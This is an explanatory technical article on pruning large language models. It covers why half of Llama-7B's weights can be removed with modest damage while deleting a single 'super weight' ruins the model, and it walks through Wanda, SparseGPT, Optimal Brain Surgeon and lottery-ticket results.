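# Pruning tolerance and catastrophic sensitivity to outlier weights in large language models

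## Two results that seem to conflict

A large language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one). Training sets the network's weights, several billion numbers that stay the same while the model is in use. Pruning sets chosen weights of a trained network to zero. Engineers do it mainly to save memory and, on suitable hardware, time. It is also useful as an experiment, because whatever a model can still do after pruning cannot have depended on the deleted weights.

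Two such experiments on Llama-7B had very different results. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *A Simple and Effective Pruning Approach for Large Language Models*, zeroed about 3.2 billion weights, half of those in the model's linear layers, and left the rest unchanged. They chose the weights with a method called Wanda, which scores each weight by its own size and the size of the inputs it multiplies. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error (lower is better), rose from 5.68 to 7.26 on WikiText, a standard test set of Wikipedia articles. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, zeroed one weight. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.67 to 1,211, and the model produced gibberish.

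Yu and colleagues call such a number a super weight. Llama-7B is not the only model with one. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) zeroed weights at published coordinates in five models and saw the same collapse. In five other models, they chose the weights by size alone, and zeroing them had no measurable effect.

### Weights, activations and the parts of a layer

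Most of the arithmetic in a language model consists of weighted sums, y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, where the w's are weights and the x's are activations, which the network computes afresh for every text. A linear layer is a matrix of weights, and each row or column produces one such sum. Zeroing w₁ removes w₁x₁ from the sum for every token, so the harm depends on the activation as much as on the weight. A weight of 0.5 contributes 0.005 when the activation is 0.01 and 200 when the activation is 400.

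Llama-7B is a transformer, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for building large language models. Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023), in *LLaMA*, gave it 32 layers and 6.7 billion weights, and a vector of 4,096 numbers represents each token on its way through. A useful way to picture that vector, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out, is as a residual stream: a running total to which every layer adds its output. Each layer makes two additions to the vector h:

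h′ = h + Attention(RMSNorm(h))

h″ = h′ + FeedForward(RMSNorm(h′))

The blocks only add to the residual stream, so a value that an early layer adds stays there until a later layer adds its negative.

Attention is the block that moves information between tokens. From each token's vector, three weight matrices compute a query, a key and a value. The block compares the current token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives a list of scores z, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares:

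aᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become shares of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The block averages the values, weighted by these shares, and a fourth matrix writes the result into the stream. Llama-7B runs 32 of these comparisons, called heads, in parallel in every layer. The shares always sum to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when no earlier token is useful.

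The feed-forward block handles one token at a time. Llama-7B uses a gated version, SwiGLU, from Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, who found that it predicted text better than the older design and frankly offered no explanation of why. It has three matrices, the gate-projection G, the up-projection U and the down-projection D:

FeedForward(x) = (Swish(xG) ⊗ xU) D

G and U each expand the 4,096 inputs to roughly 11,000 intermediate values. Swish(z) = z / (1 + exp(−z)) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative ones to nearly zero. The operator ⊗ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, so a gate value of 30 and an up value of 30 give 900. D then reduces the result to 4,096 numbers, which the block adds to the stream. The weight that Yu and colleagues deleted is one of about 45 million in the third layer's down-projection. It multiplies intermediate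 value 7003 and adds the product to coordinate 3968 of the stream.

Before either block reads the stream, RMSNorm rescales it. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, proposed this as a cheaper replacement for an older normalization that also subtracted the mean. It divides each coordinate by the root-mean-square size r of the whole vector and multiplies it by a learned constant γᵢ:

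RMSNorm(h)ᵢ = γᵢhᵢ / r, where r = √((h₁² + h₂² + … + hₙ²) / n)

If the constants are 1, the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) has r = 1 and passes through unchanged. If the last entry is 100 instead, r is about 50, and the next block receives roughly (0.02, 0.02, 0.02, 2). The first three coordinates of the stream are the same in both cases, but in the second the block receives them about fifty times smaller.

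### Measuring the damage

Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model gives to the tokens that come next. Suppose a text has four tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. Their product is 1/256, the fourth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is the reciprocal, 4. A model that gave equal probability to four options at every step would have the same perplexity. A single token with a very low probability raises perplexity a lot. If the 1/8 had been 1/8,000, the perplexity would have been about 22.

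In these terms, the intact Llama-7B assigns the right token a probability of about 18% (a geometric average). This falls to about 14% with half the weights removed, and to less than 0.1% with the super weight removed. Even that is better than guessing uniformly among the 32,000 tokens in Llama-7B's vocabulary, which would give a perplexity of 32,000. Some pruned models have a higher perplexity than that, which requires confident wrong predictions. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability, which magnifies the contrast. The average itself rises by about 0.25 when half the weights are deleted and by about 5.4 when the super weight is deleted, roughly 22 times as much.

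Accuracy on question-answering tasks shows a similar pattern. The average over seven tasks fell from 60.0% to 54.2% in Sun and colleagues' experiment, and from 70.1% to 35.1% over a partly different seven in Yu and colleagues'. Multiple-choice tasks limit how far accuracy can fall, because a broken model still picks the right option some of the time. On LAMBADA, where the model has to supply the missing last word itself, accuracy dropped from 73.5% to 0.5%.

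Sparsity is the fraction of weights that are zero after pruning. A damage curve plots performance against sparsity, and it is graceful if performance falls slowly and abrupt if performance drops at a threshold. *The Sparsity Whisperer* (2026) reports the perplexities below for Llama 2 7B, the successor to Llama-7B. Magnitude pruning deletes the smallest weights. SparseGPT, a 2023 method by Frantar and Alistarh, also adjusts the weights that remain.

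| Sparsity | 50% | 55% | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude | 14.90 | 59.26 | 3,700 | 37,000 | 52,000 | 48,000 |
| Wanda | 6.31 | 7.12 | 9.21 | 18.69 | 60.12 | 287.6 |
| SparseGPT | 6.09 | 6.67 | 7.86 | 10.60 | 15.89 | 26.70 |

(Absolute values shift with the test settings. For the same model and method at 50%, Sun and colleagues have 6.42 and *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* (2026) has 6.92, so comparisons are safest within one paper.)

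Wanda's perplexity rises slowly at first, then steeply as more weights are removed. It grows by an eighth from 50% to 55% sparsity, but nearly quintuples from 70% to 75%. *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* reports a perplexity of 2,226 at 80%, which again means gibberish. Larger models hold up better. Llama 2 70B, with ten times the weights, is still at 17.95 when Wanda has removed three quarters of them. At low sparsity, perplexity can stay almost flat. Sun and colleagues pruned OPT-13B, an older model with a perplexity of 10.13, and got 10.09, 10.07 and 10.09 at 10%, 20% and 30% sparsity. So "half the weights are dispensable" describes only the part of the curve before perplexity rises sharply.

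Researchers also remove activations, and the result depends on what they replace them with. Zero ablation sets an activation to zero, while mean ablation sets it to its average over many inputs. If an activation is close to 1,000 in every text, zero ablation may wreck the model while mean ablation changes almost nothing. Together, these results would indicate that later layers need the constant 1,000 but get little or no information from the activation's variation. If the activation instead varied between 0 and 2,000 depending on the text, mean ablation would erase that variation too. A weight has the same value for every input, so mean ablation doesn't apply to it, and deleting it is equivalent to zero ablation of one product in one sum. The collapse of a model after it loses a super weight therefore doesn't show, by itself, whether the model lost information about the text or just a large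 constant.

### Many or few, random or chosen, repaired or not

Removing more weights generally does more harm if the method of choosing them is fixed, but the number removed does not predict the harm across different methods. Deleting only the super weight from Llama-7B raised perplexity to 1,211. As a control, Yu and colleagues kept the super weight and deleted the 7,000 other largest weights, some of them larger than the super weight, and perplexity rose only to 6.08. When Sun and colleagues removed 3.2 billion weights, perplexity was 7.26.

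These cases differ in which weights were removed, and none of the choices was random. Wanda deletes the weights with the lowest scores. Yu and colleagues looked for a weight whose removal would do the greatest harm. A random half of Llama-7B's weights would include the super weight half the time, so the model cannot safely lose any half of its weights, though people sometimes describe the pruning result that way. Somebody who deleted only 1,000 random weights from the 6.5 billion in the linear layers would hit the super weight about once in 6.5 million tries, and would probably conclude that the model was robust to small damage.

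The damage at a given sparsity depends heavily on the pruning method, even when comparing two methods that both aim to remove unimportant weights. Pythia-12B, another open model, has a perplexity of 8.59. After removing a fifth of its weights, Sun and colleagues measured a perplexity of 8.60 with Wanda and about 200,000 with magnitude pruning. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) examines internal features instead of predictions in three smaller models, and finds that Wanda preserves them up to 3.7 times better than magnitude pruning at equal sparsity.

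A pruned model's good score may also partly reflect repairs to the remaining weights. Some methods adjust these weights to make up for the missing ones, and some researchers retrain the pruned network. The table above suggests that repair matters more as sparsity rises, but SparseGPT also selects different weights from Wanda, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair. Sun and colleagues ran a cleaner test on Llama-7B by keeping Wanda's scoring rule and adding a weight update. The update brought no improvement at 50% sparsity but cut perplexity from 84.5 to 29.7 at 70%. Retraining did help at 50% sparsity, where three days on four GPUs lowered perplexity from 7.26 to 5.98, close to the original model's 5.68.

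The opening comparison is fair in this respect, because the perplexities of 7.26 and 1,211 both come from models whose remaining weights were left unchanged. Comparing 5.98 with 1,211 would be unfair, because the model that scored 5.98 was trained for three days after pruning.

The two results are compatible as long as the super weight is outside the set of 3.2 billion weights that were pruned. Llama-7B can lose that whole set with modest damage and still need the super weight. Wanda removes the weights it ranks as least important, so it ought to keep the super weight. The pruned model's score of 7.26 is good evidence that it did, since a model without its super weight would hardly predict that well.

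The two results are consistent with each other, but that explains neither of them. Sun and colleagues did not change the surviving weights, so the remaining half must already have been capable of most of the prediction before pruning. It is unclear why training produced three billion other weights that add so little. The model without its super weight still has all its other weights, including those that Wanda would have removed, yet they cannot make up for the missing one. An explanation would need to describe how both results can hold in the same network.

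## Why most weights can be removed

Long before there were large language models, *Optimal Brain Damage* (Le Cun, Denker and Solla, 1989) reported that one can "delete half (or more) of the weights" of a reasonable network and get one that works as well or better. The paper also derived an estimate of how much each deletion increases the network's error. Each assumption in the derivation is a condition under which removing a weight adds little error, and the weakest assumption explains much of what goes wrong later.

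### The cost of deleting one weight

The direct way to price a weight is to delete it, measure the loss (the error that training minimizes) and put the weight back. That takes one full evaluation per weight, and far more for every pair or larger group. Le Cun and colleagues instead estimated the cost from the shape of the loss around the trained weights. If E is the loss and each weight uᵢ changes by δuᵢ, a Taylor expansion gives

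δE = Σᵢ gᵢδuᵢ + ½ Σᵢ hᵢᵢδuᵢ² + ½ Σᵢ≠ⱼ hᵢⱼδuᵢδuⱼ + higher-order terms

Here gᵢ is the slope of the loss along weight i, and hᵢᵢ is the curvature, the rate at which that slope changes. The cross term hᵢⱼ measures how much a change in weight j alters the slope along weight i. Together the h's form a matrix called the Hessian. Three assumptions get rid of most of the expression:

- Training has reached a minimum, so every slope is zero and the first sum vanishes.
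- The loss is close to quadratic over the distance that a deletion covers, so the higher-order terms are negligible.
- Deleting several weights costs the sum of what each deletion would cost alone, so the cross terms can go.

Deleting weight k means changing it by −uₖ. What remains is the saliency, the estimated rise in loss:

sₖ = hₖₖuₖ² / 2

Removing a weight therefore barely raises the loss if the weight is small or the loss is nearly flat along it. A weight of 2 with a curvature of 0.001 has a saliency of 0.002, while a weight of 0.1 with a curvature of 1 has a saliency of 0.005. Magnitude pruning would remove the second weight because it is smaller, even though the first has the lower saliency. In a weighted sum, the curvature for a weight is proportional to the mean square of its input, so saliency also depends on the activations.

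Le Cun and colleagues tried this on a network that read handwritten digits from zip codes. The network had 2,578 adjustable weights, many of them shared between connections, and was trained on about 9,300 examples and tested on 3,350. Deleting weights in order of saliency raised the loss much less than deleting them in order of size. Random deletion raised the loss so much that its curve did not fit on the same plot. Without retraining, the summed saliencies predicted the actual loss well up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, after which the loss rose faster than predicted. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights (60%) with almost no change in performance on the training or test set.

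Optimal Brain Damage attributes the gap between predicted and actual error beyond 30% deletion partly to higher-order terms, which matter more once larger weights are removed, and partly to cross terms. The second explanation is plausible because there are so many cross terms. Deleting 800 weights involves 800 curvature terms but about 320,000 pairs of weights, and the formula ignores the cross term for every pair.

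The choice of metric mattered in 1989 too. In an earlier version of the network, which had 10,000 weights, the saliencies suggested that an entire layer could be removed. Removing it halved the number of weights and increased the squared error on the training set tenfold. On the test set, the squared error rose by only 50%, and the network misclassified fewer digits than before.

### Adjusting the weights that remain

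Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the assumptions about the minimum and the quadratic shape but dropped the one about cross terms. Their method, Optimal Brain Surgeon, looks for the weight whose deletion does least harm after the best possible adjustment of all the others. Formally, it minimizes ½ δwᵀHδw, where H is the Hessian, subject to weight q ending at zero. The solution gives both the adjustment and its cost:

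δw = −(w_q / [H⁻¹]_qq) H⁻¹e_q

L_q = w_q² / (2[H⁻¹]_qq)

The vector e_q has a 1 in position q and zeros elsewhere, and [H⁻¹]_qq is the matching diagonal entry of the inverse Hessian. If all cross terms are zero, this entry is 1/h_qq and L_q equals Le Cun's saliency. Otherwise L_q is the same or lower, because the method can always leave the other weights unchanged. After each deletion, the method updates the surviving weights, recomputes the inverse Hessian and picks the next weight to delete.

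Even in a nine-weight network that computed XOR (output 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1), magnitude pruning, Optimal Brain Damage and Optimal Brain Surgeon each chose a different weight to delete. Retraining could not bring the error back to zero after the deletions made by the first two methods, whereas Optimal Brain Surgeon kept it at zero without retraining. On the three MONK's problems benchmarks, Optimal Brain Surgeon cut networks from 58 weights to 14, from 39 to 15 and from 39 to 4 without changing their accuracy. Hassibi and Stork also report, with some surprise, that the Hessian had large cross terms in every problem they studied. A follow-up by Hassibi, Stork and Wolff (1993), *Optimal Brain Surgeon*, adds that the retraining Optimal Brain Damage needs may itself make a network generalize worse.

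The drawback is the size of the Hessian. Le Cun's small network had a Hessian with 6.5 million entries, too many to compute comfortably at the time, and Llama-7B's would have about 4.5 × 10¹⁹. Descendants of Optimal Brain Surgeon for language models, such as SparseGPT, therefore have to approximate it.

### Two weights on one input

A network with two weights is enough to show why the cross terms matter. Suppose both weights read the same input x, which averages zero and has a variance of 1, so that the output is y = w₁x + w₂x. Let the loss be half the mean squared change in the output compared with the intact network. Then the cost of any change to the weights is

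δE = ½(δw₁ + δw₂)²

The intact network is at a minimum of the loss, and the loss is exactly quadratic, so two of Le Cun's three assumptions hold. Any error in the predicted effect of pruning therefore comes from the third, which is that the loss increase from removing several weights equals the sum of the increases from removing each one alone.

| Weights deleted | Cost if the weights are 1 and 1 | Cost if the weights are 1 and −1 |
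|---|---|---|
| First only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second only | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sum of the separate costs | 1 | 1 |
| Both together | 2 | 0 |

Consider a network that multiplies the same input x by two weights and adds the results. If both weights are 1, the output is 2x. Deleting one weight causes an error of x, and deleting both causes an error of 2x, which quadruples the squared error. If the weights are 1 and −1, the output is zero. Deleting either weight alone still causes an error of magnitude x, but deleting both causes no error. Each of the four weights has the same saliency, the squared error from deleting it alone, so even exact saliencies can't distinguish the two networks.

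In the first case, after deleting one of the two equal weights, doubling the other restores the output exactly. Optimal Brain Surgeon gives almost this repair. The Hessian here has no inverse because all four entries are 1, but Hassibi and Stork add a tiny constant to the diagonal, which makes it invertible. With a constant of 0.0001, the formula moves the remaining weight from 1 to 1.9999. In the second case, the best repair after deleting the 1 is to set the −1 to zero as well.

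But the free deletion uses up the spare capacity. The remaining weight is now 2, and deleting it does 2 units of damage, compared with 0.5 if it had been deleted at the start. A network can have many weights that could each be removed alone, yet no large set that could be removed together. If ten weights of 1 read the same input, the damage from deleting each one separately adds up to 5, but deleting all ten does 50, because the damage from deleting k of them is k²/2. This is one way to get a damage curve that starts flat and then steepens, though the example doesn't establish that it is the reason in Llama 2.

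Optimal Brain Surgeon takes account of the surviving weights but still selects weights for removal one at a time. In *The Combinatorial Brain Surgeon*, Yu, Serra and colleagues (2022) treat the choice of the whole set as a single optimization problem, in which the effect of removing a weight depends on which others are removed. Solving this exactly is infeasible for networks of realistic size, so they start from a reasonable set and keep swapping weights in and out as long as the estimated loss falls. This beat other selection methods at high sparsity, where the cross terms between removed weights should matter most. *Scalable iterative pruning of large language and vision models* (2024) applies the same formulation to larger models.

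### Lottery tickets

If a network works with a tenth of its weights, why not train a network of that size in the first place? For a long time the answer was that it didn't work. Researchers who took the pruned architecture and trained it from new random weights got a worse network than the one they had pruned. Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found an exception, with the following procedure:

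1. Give a network random starting weights and save a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete some percentage of the trained weights, smallest first, and record which ones survive. This record is the mask.
4. Reset the survivors to their saved starting values, and train this smaller network on its own.

Pruning works better in rounds, each of which removes about 20% of the remaining weights and resets the rest to their starting values. Ten rounds leave about 11% of the weights. Frankle and Carbin call the smaller network a winning ticket if it learns at least as fast as the full one and reaches the same accuracy. The name reflects the idea that its weights started with good values by chance.

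Their smallest test network, LeNet, had 266,000 weights and classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. It reached its lowest validation loss 38% sooner with 21% of its weights than with all of them. With 13.5%, it was about 0.3 percentage points more accurate than the full network, and its accuracy fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6%, or fewer than 10,000 weights. Three convolutional networks tested on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, had peak accuracy gains of 3.3 to 3.5 percentage points and stayed above their original accuracy until only about 2% of their weights remained.

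The control network kept the mask but started from new random values. For LeNet, its accuracy fell below the original network's when 21% of the weights remained, while the ticket with its original starting values did not fall below that level until 2.9% remained. So at high sparsity, accuracy depended on the starting values as well as the arrangement of the connections.

The lottery ticket procedure did not work on larger networks. *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) tested it on VGG-16, an image classifier with 14.7 million weights and 93.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. With the same 1.5% of its weights kept, the network reached 90.9% when trained from its original starting values and 91.0% from new random ones, so the original values gave no advantage.

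Resetting the surviving weights to their values from slightly later, after a little training of the full network, helped. The necessary point was 0.8% of the way into training for ResNet-20 and 1.6% for VGG-16. For Inception-v3 and ResNet-50, which are larger networks trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, it was 3.5% and 5.5%. Frankle and colleagues attribute the need for a later reset point to the randomness of training. They trained two copies of a network on the same data in different random orders, then mixed the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the error stays low for every mixture, both copies have ended up in the same low-error region. The very sparse subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy only when they passed this test, and larger networks passed it only after some training.

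Rewinding changed the claim, because a network rewound to step 1,000 no longer has random starting weights. The 2019 paper therefore calls such a network "matching" instead of a winning ticket. Frankle's thesis, also titled *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, states that the result holds "from an early point in training" for typical vision networks.

### How the interpretation changed

The experiments show that a small subnetwork can learn a task well on its own, but they are often taken as evidence that the full network consists of such a subnetwork plus unneeded weights. Frankle and Carbin conjectured that training "seeks out and trains" a well-initialized subnetwork, but they marked this as untested, and their procedure could not have tested it. They did not examine the full network again after step 3. They trained the ticket alone, and it reached its own final weights, so the results provide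 little evidence about how the full network uses all of its weights together.

There is also evidence against a single special subnetwork. Grosse and Backes (2020), in *How many winning tickets are there in one DNN?*, repeated the procedure five times from each of five sets of starting weights, letting the order of the data vary. Every run gave a different ticket, and tickets from the same starting weights overlapped barely more than random masks would. Partly fixing the randomness raised the overlap above chance. The experiments used small image networks and short training runs, but if one set of starting weights contains many nearly unrelated tickets, the full network can hardly be identical to any one of them.

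A ticket's success also depends on the large network. Evci, Ioannou and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Flow in Sparse Neural Networks and How Lottery Tickets Win*, compared trained tickets with the pruned network that supplied their mask. For ResNet-50 with 80% of its weights removed, the pruned network reached 75.6% accuracy and the tickets 75.7%. Networks with the same mask but random starting weights reached 71.2%. The tickets' predictions differed from the pruned network's on 9.4% of test images, while those of the randomly started networks differed on 20.3%. Even pruned networks from separate full training runs, which were equally accurate, differed from it on 16.2%. The tickets had therefore largely relearned a solution that the full network had already learned. This makes their success much less surprising, and poor evidence that the large network was unnecessary.

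Some of the information about that solution can come from the mask. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that let a network with random, untrained weights correctly classify 86% of MNIST digits and 41% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 10% for guessing. Choosing which weights to delete can therefore partly replace training. They also argued that the signs of the starting weights matter more than their exact values.

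Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) take the point about signs further in *Find A Winning Sign*. They keep only the mask and the sign of each surviving weight and randomly redraw all the sizes. Earlier attempts had failed, which they trace to the constants in the normalization layers, whose size matters more than their sign. Their method trains the network to tolerate resetting these constants. Across several architectures and datasets, newly randomized networks could then train to an accuracy close to that of the full network. On this account, the original draw was not particularly lucky, and a ticket mostly needs a pattern of signs, which it can get from a trained network. Oh and colleagues also maintain that rewound subnetworks are not winning tickets in the original sense.

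Two papers disagree, at least in emphasis, about how much the exact mask matters. *Bayesian Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2026) finds the original tickets best overall, but for two of its networks, ResNet18 and VGG11, it reports comparable accuracy after shuffling the mask within each layer or redrawing the weights. Shuffling across layers destroyed the advantage, so for these networks much of the benefit seems to come from how many weights each layer keeps. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) finds detailed structure in very small networks. Keeping a chosen quarter of the first layer's untrained weights was enough to produce many of the weight patterns that encode features, and training then raised accuracy from 0.856 to 0.963. Both could be right, since a toy model may depend on individual connections in a way that a network with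 millions of weights does not.

None of this yet explains why there is so much to remove. The best quantitative answer from this line of work goes back to curvature. Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, estimate the largest fraction f of weights that one can delete in a single round and still recover the original accuracy by retraining:

f < (1/D) Σᵢ rᵢ² / (R² + rᵢ²)

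D is the number of weights before the round, and R is the distance the deletion moves the network in weight space. Each rᵢ is how far the network can move along direction i before the error rises noticeably, so it is large where the loss is flat. A direction with rᵢ ten times R contributes 0.99 to the sum, and one with rᵢ a tenth of R contributes 0.01. The removable fraction is therefore roughly the share of directions in which the loss stays flat over a distance of at least R.

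The bound assumes random deletion, and it predicted the limits of random deletion well in the image classifiers that Paul and colleagues tested. Deleting the smallest weights did slightly better because small weights tended to lie along flatter directions of the loss, though they leave open why. The loss became more sharply curved as the networks got sparser, so each further round could safely remove less. This is why pruning in rounds beats pruning all at once, and retraining between rounds helps by producing new small weights.

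All of these networks are small by current standards. VGG-19, one of the larger ones in Frankle and Carbin's experiments, has 20 million weights, about a three-hundredth as many as Llama-7B. Wanda's result on Llama-7B is also stricter in one respect. The surviving weights were not changed, so the result cannot depend on flat directions that a network can reach only by retraining. The deleted weights must already have contributed little, or their contributions must have largely cancelled.

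## One-shot pruning and the outliers it must keep

Optimal Brain Surgeon is impractical for a large language model because the Hessian is too big to compute. *SparseGPT* (Frantar and Alistarh, 2023) avoided this by replacing the whole model's loss with a much smaller problem for each linear layer. The method removed half the weights of OPT-175B, an open model with 175 billion weights, in about four hours on one GPU. Perplexity on WikiText fell from 8.35 to 8.21, a slight improvement that seems to be specific to that dataset.

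### One layer at a time

Run some sample text through the model and record the inputs to one layer as a matrix X, with a column for each token. The layer's weights W turn these inputs into the outputs WX. Pruning the layer means choosing a mask M of zeros and ones, and possibly new values Ŵ for the surviving weights, so that the outputs change as little as possible:

minimize ‖WX − (M ⊙ Ŵ)X‖²

The expression sums the squared error over all outputs and tokens. Frantar and Alistarh used 128 passages of 2,048 tokens from C4, a collection of web text. They pruned the layers in order and put them back together, without using gradients of the model's own loss.

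Optimal Brain Surgeon fits this problem much better than the one it was designed for. The layer's error is exactly quadratic in the weights and is at its minimum of zero before pruning. Each output depends on a single row of W, so weights in different rows have no cross terms. All rows are multiplied by the same inputs, so they share one Hessian, XXᵀ (up to a constant factor). For a layer with 4,096 inputs, that matrix has about 17 million entries.

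The drawback is that errors of the same size in a layer's output count equally, even if one has no effect on later layers and another changes the prediction.

### SparseGPT and Wanda

If the mask is fixed, linear regression gives the best values for the surviving weights. But each row has its own mask, so each row needs its own matrix inversion, which is far too slow for a large model. SparseGPT avoids this by processing the columns of W from left to right, each of which holds the weights for one input. When it deletes a weight, it uses the Optimal Brain Surgeon formula to adjust only the weights further right in the same row. At each step, every row has the same set of adjustable columns, so all rows can use the same sequence of inverse matrices, and each inverse can be computed quickly from the one before. The correction is somewhat weaker than the best possible one because the weights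 on the left stay fixed.

SparseGPT chooses the mask as it prunes a layer, 128 columns at a time. In each block, it deletes the weights whose removal would add the least error under the Optimal Brain Surgeon criterion. Frantar and Alistarh chose this over the simpler method of deleting the same share of every column because language models have a few highly sensitive outlier features, which are coordinates of the hidden state that are unusually large for many tokens. SparseGPT can keep most of the weights that multiply such a coordinate and delete more from other columns in the block.

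Wanda leaves out the corrections and most of the Hessian. Its score for the weight from input j to output i is

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the square root of the summed squares of input j over the sample text. To reach 50% sparsity, Wanda deletes the lower-scoring half of each row, so every output loses the same share of its weights. Sun and colleagues show that the square of this score is what remains of SparseGPT's criterion after setting all the cross terms to zero. They also describe Wanda as a revival of Optimal Brain Damage that measures the error in a layer's output instead of the training loss. Computing the scores for Llama-7B took 0.54 seconds, compared with 203 seconds for SparseGPT.

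Sun and colleagues measured these WikiText perplexities at 50% sparsity:

| Method | Llama-7B | Llama-13B | Llama-30B | Llama-65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 5.68 | 5.09 | 4.77 | 3.56 |
| Magnitude | 17.29 | 20.21 | 7.54 | 5.90 |
| SparseGPT | 7.22 | 6.21 | 5.31 | 4.57 |
| Wanda | 7.26 | 6.15 | 5.24 | 4.57 |

Wanda and SparseGPT perform about equally well, even though only SparseGPT corrects the remaining weights. At this sparsity, choosing which weights to remove matters much more than correcting the rest. Adding a correction to magnitude pruning lowered Llama-7B's perplexity only to 12.56. The pruned Llama-65B, which has roughly 32 billion weights left, predicts text slightly better than the intact Llama-30B.

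### Small weights on large inputs

The example below uses a row of four weights with invented numbers to show how magnitude pruning goes wrong. The inputs are uncorrelated, and "input size" means an input's root mean square over the sample text.

| Input | Weight | Input size | Wanda's score | Magnitude pruning | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 1 | 0.8 | keeps | keeps |
| B | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | keeps | deletes |
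| C | 0.3 | 2 | 0.6 | deletes | deletes |
| D | 0.02 | 100 | 2.0 | deletes | keeps |

Magnitude pruning deletes the weight on D because it is by far the smallest, although it contributes more to the output than any other weight in the row. The mean square of the intact output is 0.8² + 0.5² + 0.6² + 2² = 5.25. Magnitude pruning removes two products that account for 4.36 of this, or 83%, while Wanda removes two that account for 0.61, or 12%.

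When inputs move together, SparseGPT can also compensate for a deleted weight by adjusting another. If input C were always twice input B, it could delete a weight of -0.5 on B and lower the weight on C from 0.3 to 0.05 without changing the output.

In real models, outlier features can be about 100 times as large as typical hidden-state values, so the input sizes in the table are plausible. Ignoring these outliers can severely damage a model. Frantar and Alistarh found that OPT-175B tolerates magnitude pruning only up to about 10% sparsity and collapses beyond 30%, while SparseGPT reached 60% sparsity with a comparable rise in perplexity. At 50% sparsity, magnitude pruning gave a perplexity of about 43,000 and cut accuracy on LAMBADA from 75.59% to 0.02%. The model pruned with SparseGPT scored 78.47%.

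Larger models could lose half their weights with less damage, but the choice of which weights to remove mattered more. At 50% sparsity, SparseGPT raised perplexity by about 1 for the OPT model with 2.7 billion weights and not at all for the one with 66 billion. Frantar and Alistarh speculate that larger models have more weights than they need. Yet magnitude pruning generally did more harm to the larger models, with perplexities of 265 at 2.7 billion weights and about 4,200 at 66 billion.

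Magnitude pruning at 50% keeps Llama-7B's super weight, because it is one of the few thousand largest weights in the model, but perplexity still triples. The damage must come from the smaller weights that pruning deletes, so the loss of a super weight does not explain these failures.

One of Sun and colleagues' comparisons suggests that the excess damage from magnitude pruning comes from removing weights on large inputs. They repeated magnitude pruning on Llama-7B, but ranked each weight only against the others that read the same input, so that every input kept half its weights, however small they were. Perplexity fell from 17.29 to 8.86, although the ranking still did not use the activations. Most of the excess damage therefore came from removing far more than half the weights on some inputs. This result is what one would expect if those inputs were the outliers, though the experiment does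 not identify them.

A language model can therefore lose half its weights with a modest drop in performance, as long as the remaining half includes any super weight that produces an outlier activation and enough of the weights that are applied to such activations.

This condition matters more for some models than for others. Choenni and Titov (2025), in *M-Wanda*, pruned six models to 50% sparsity and averaged perplexity over 15 languages. For Llama 3 8B, the average was 403 with magnitude pruning and 19.59 with Wanda. For Bloomz-7b1, magnitude pruning did nearly as well as Wanda (29.64 against 24.71), even though it ignores activations. The Llama result partly reflects language, since magnitude pruning left its English perplexity reasonable and did most of its damage in other languages. In Frantar and Alistarh's tests, BLOOM-176B, a larger relative of Bloomz, also tolerated magnitude pruning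 up to 30% sparsity, compared with 10% for OPT-175B.

### Protecting the outliers

Wanda scores a weight by its magnitude and the size of its input, regardless of which output it affects. It should still keep a super weight, because a super weight is a large weight on an input that is huge for at least some tokens. Squaring the inputs makes the score sensitive to such spikes. An input that equals 1,000 at one token and 1 at the other 2,047 has an average size of about 1.5, but a root mean square of about 22.

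Nobody seems to have published the obvious check of looking up a super weight's coordinates in a Wanda or SparseGPT mask. Subramanian and colleagues deleted super weights directly and did not examine pruning masks. The argument that Wanda and SparseGPT keep super weights is based on their scoring rules and on how well the pruned models still predict.

Wanda can identify the important inputs from little text. Llama-7B had a perplexity of 7.26 when pruned using 128 passages and 7.66 when pruned using only one. This suggests that the inputs that need protection are largely the same from one text to another, though an input's average size is also easy to estimate from a small sample.

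Outlier Weighed Layerwise sparsity (OWL), a 2024 method by Yin and colleagues, protects outliers by pruning less from layers that have more of them. Wanda and SparseGPT usually remove the same share of weights from every layer because, as *Prune Gradually, Adapt Sparsely* points out, their scores can't be compared between layers. According to Choenni and Titov, OWL counts the values in each layer that exceed the mean by a chosen factor. It then keeps each layer's sparsity within a fixed distance of the overall target. With a 60% target and a limit of 4 percentage points, layers can range from 56% to 64%.

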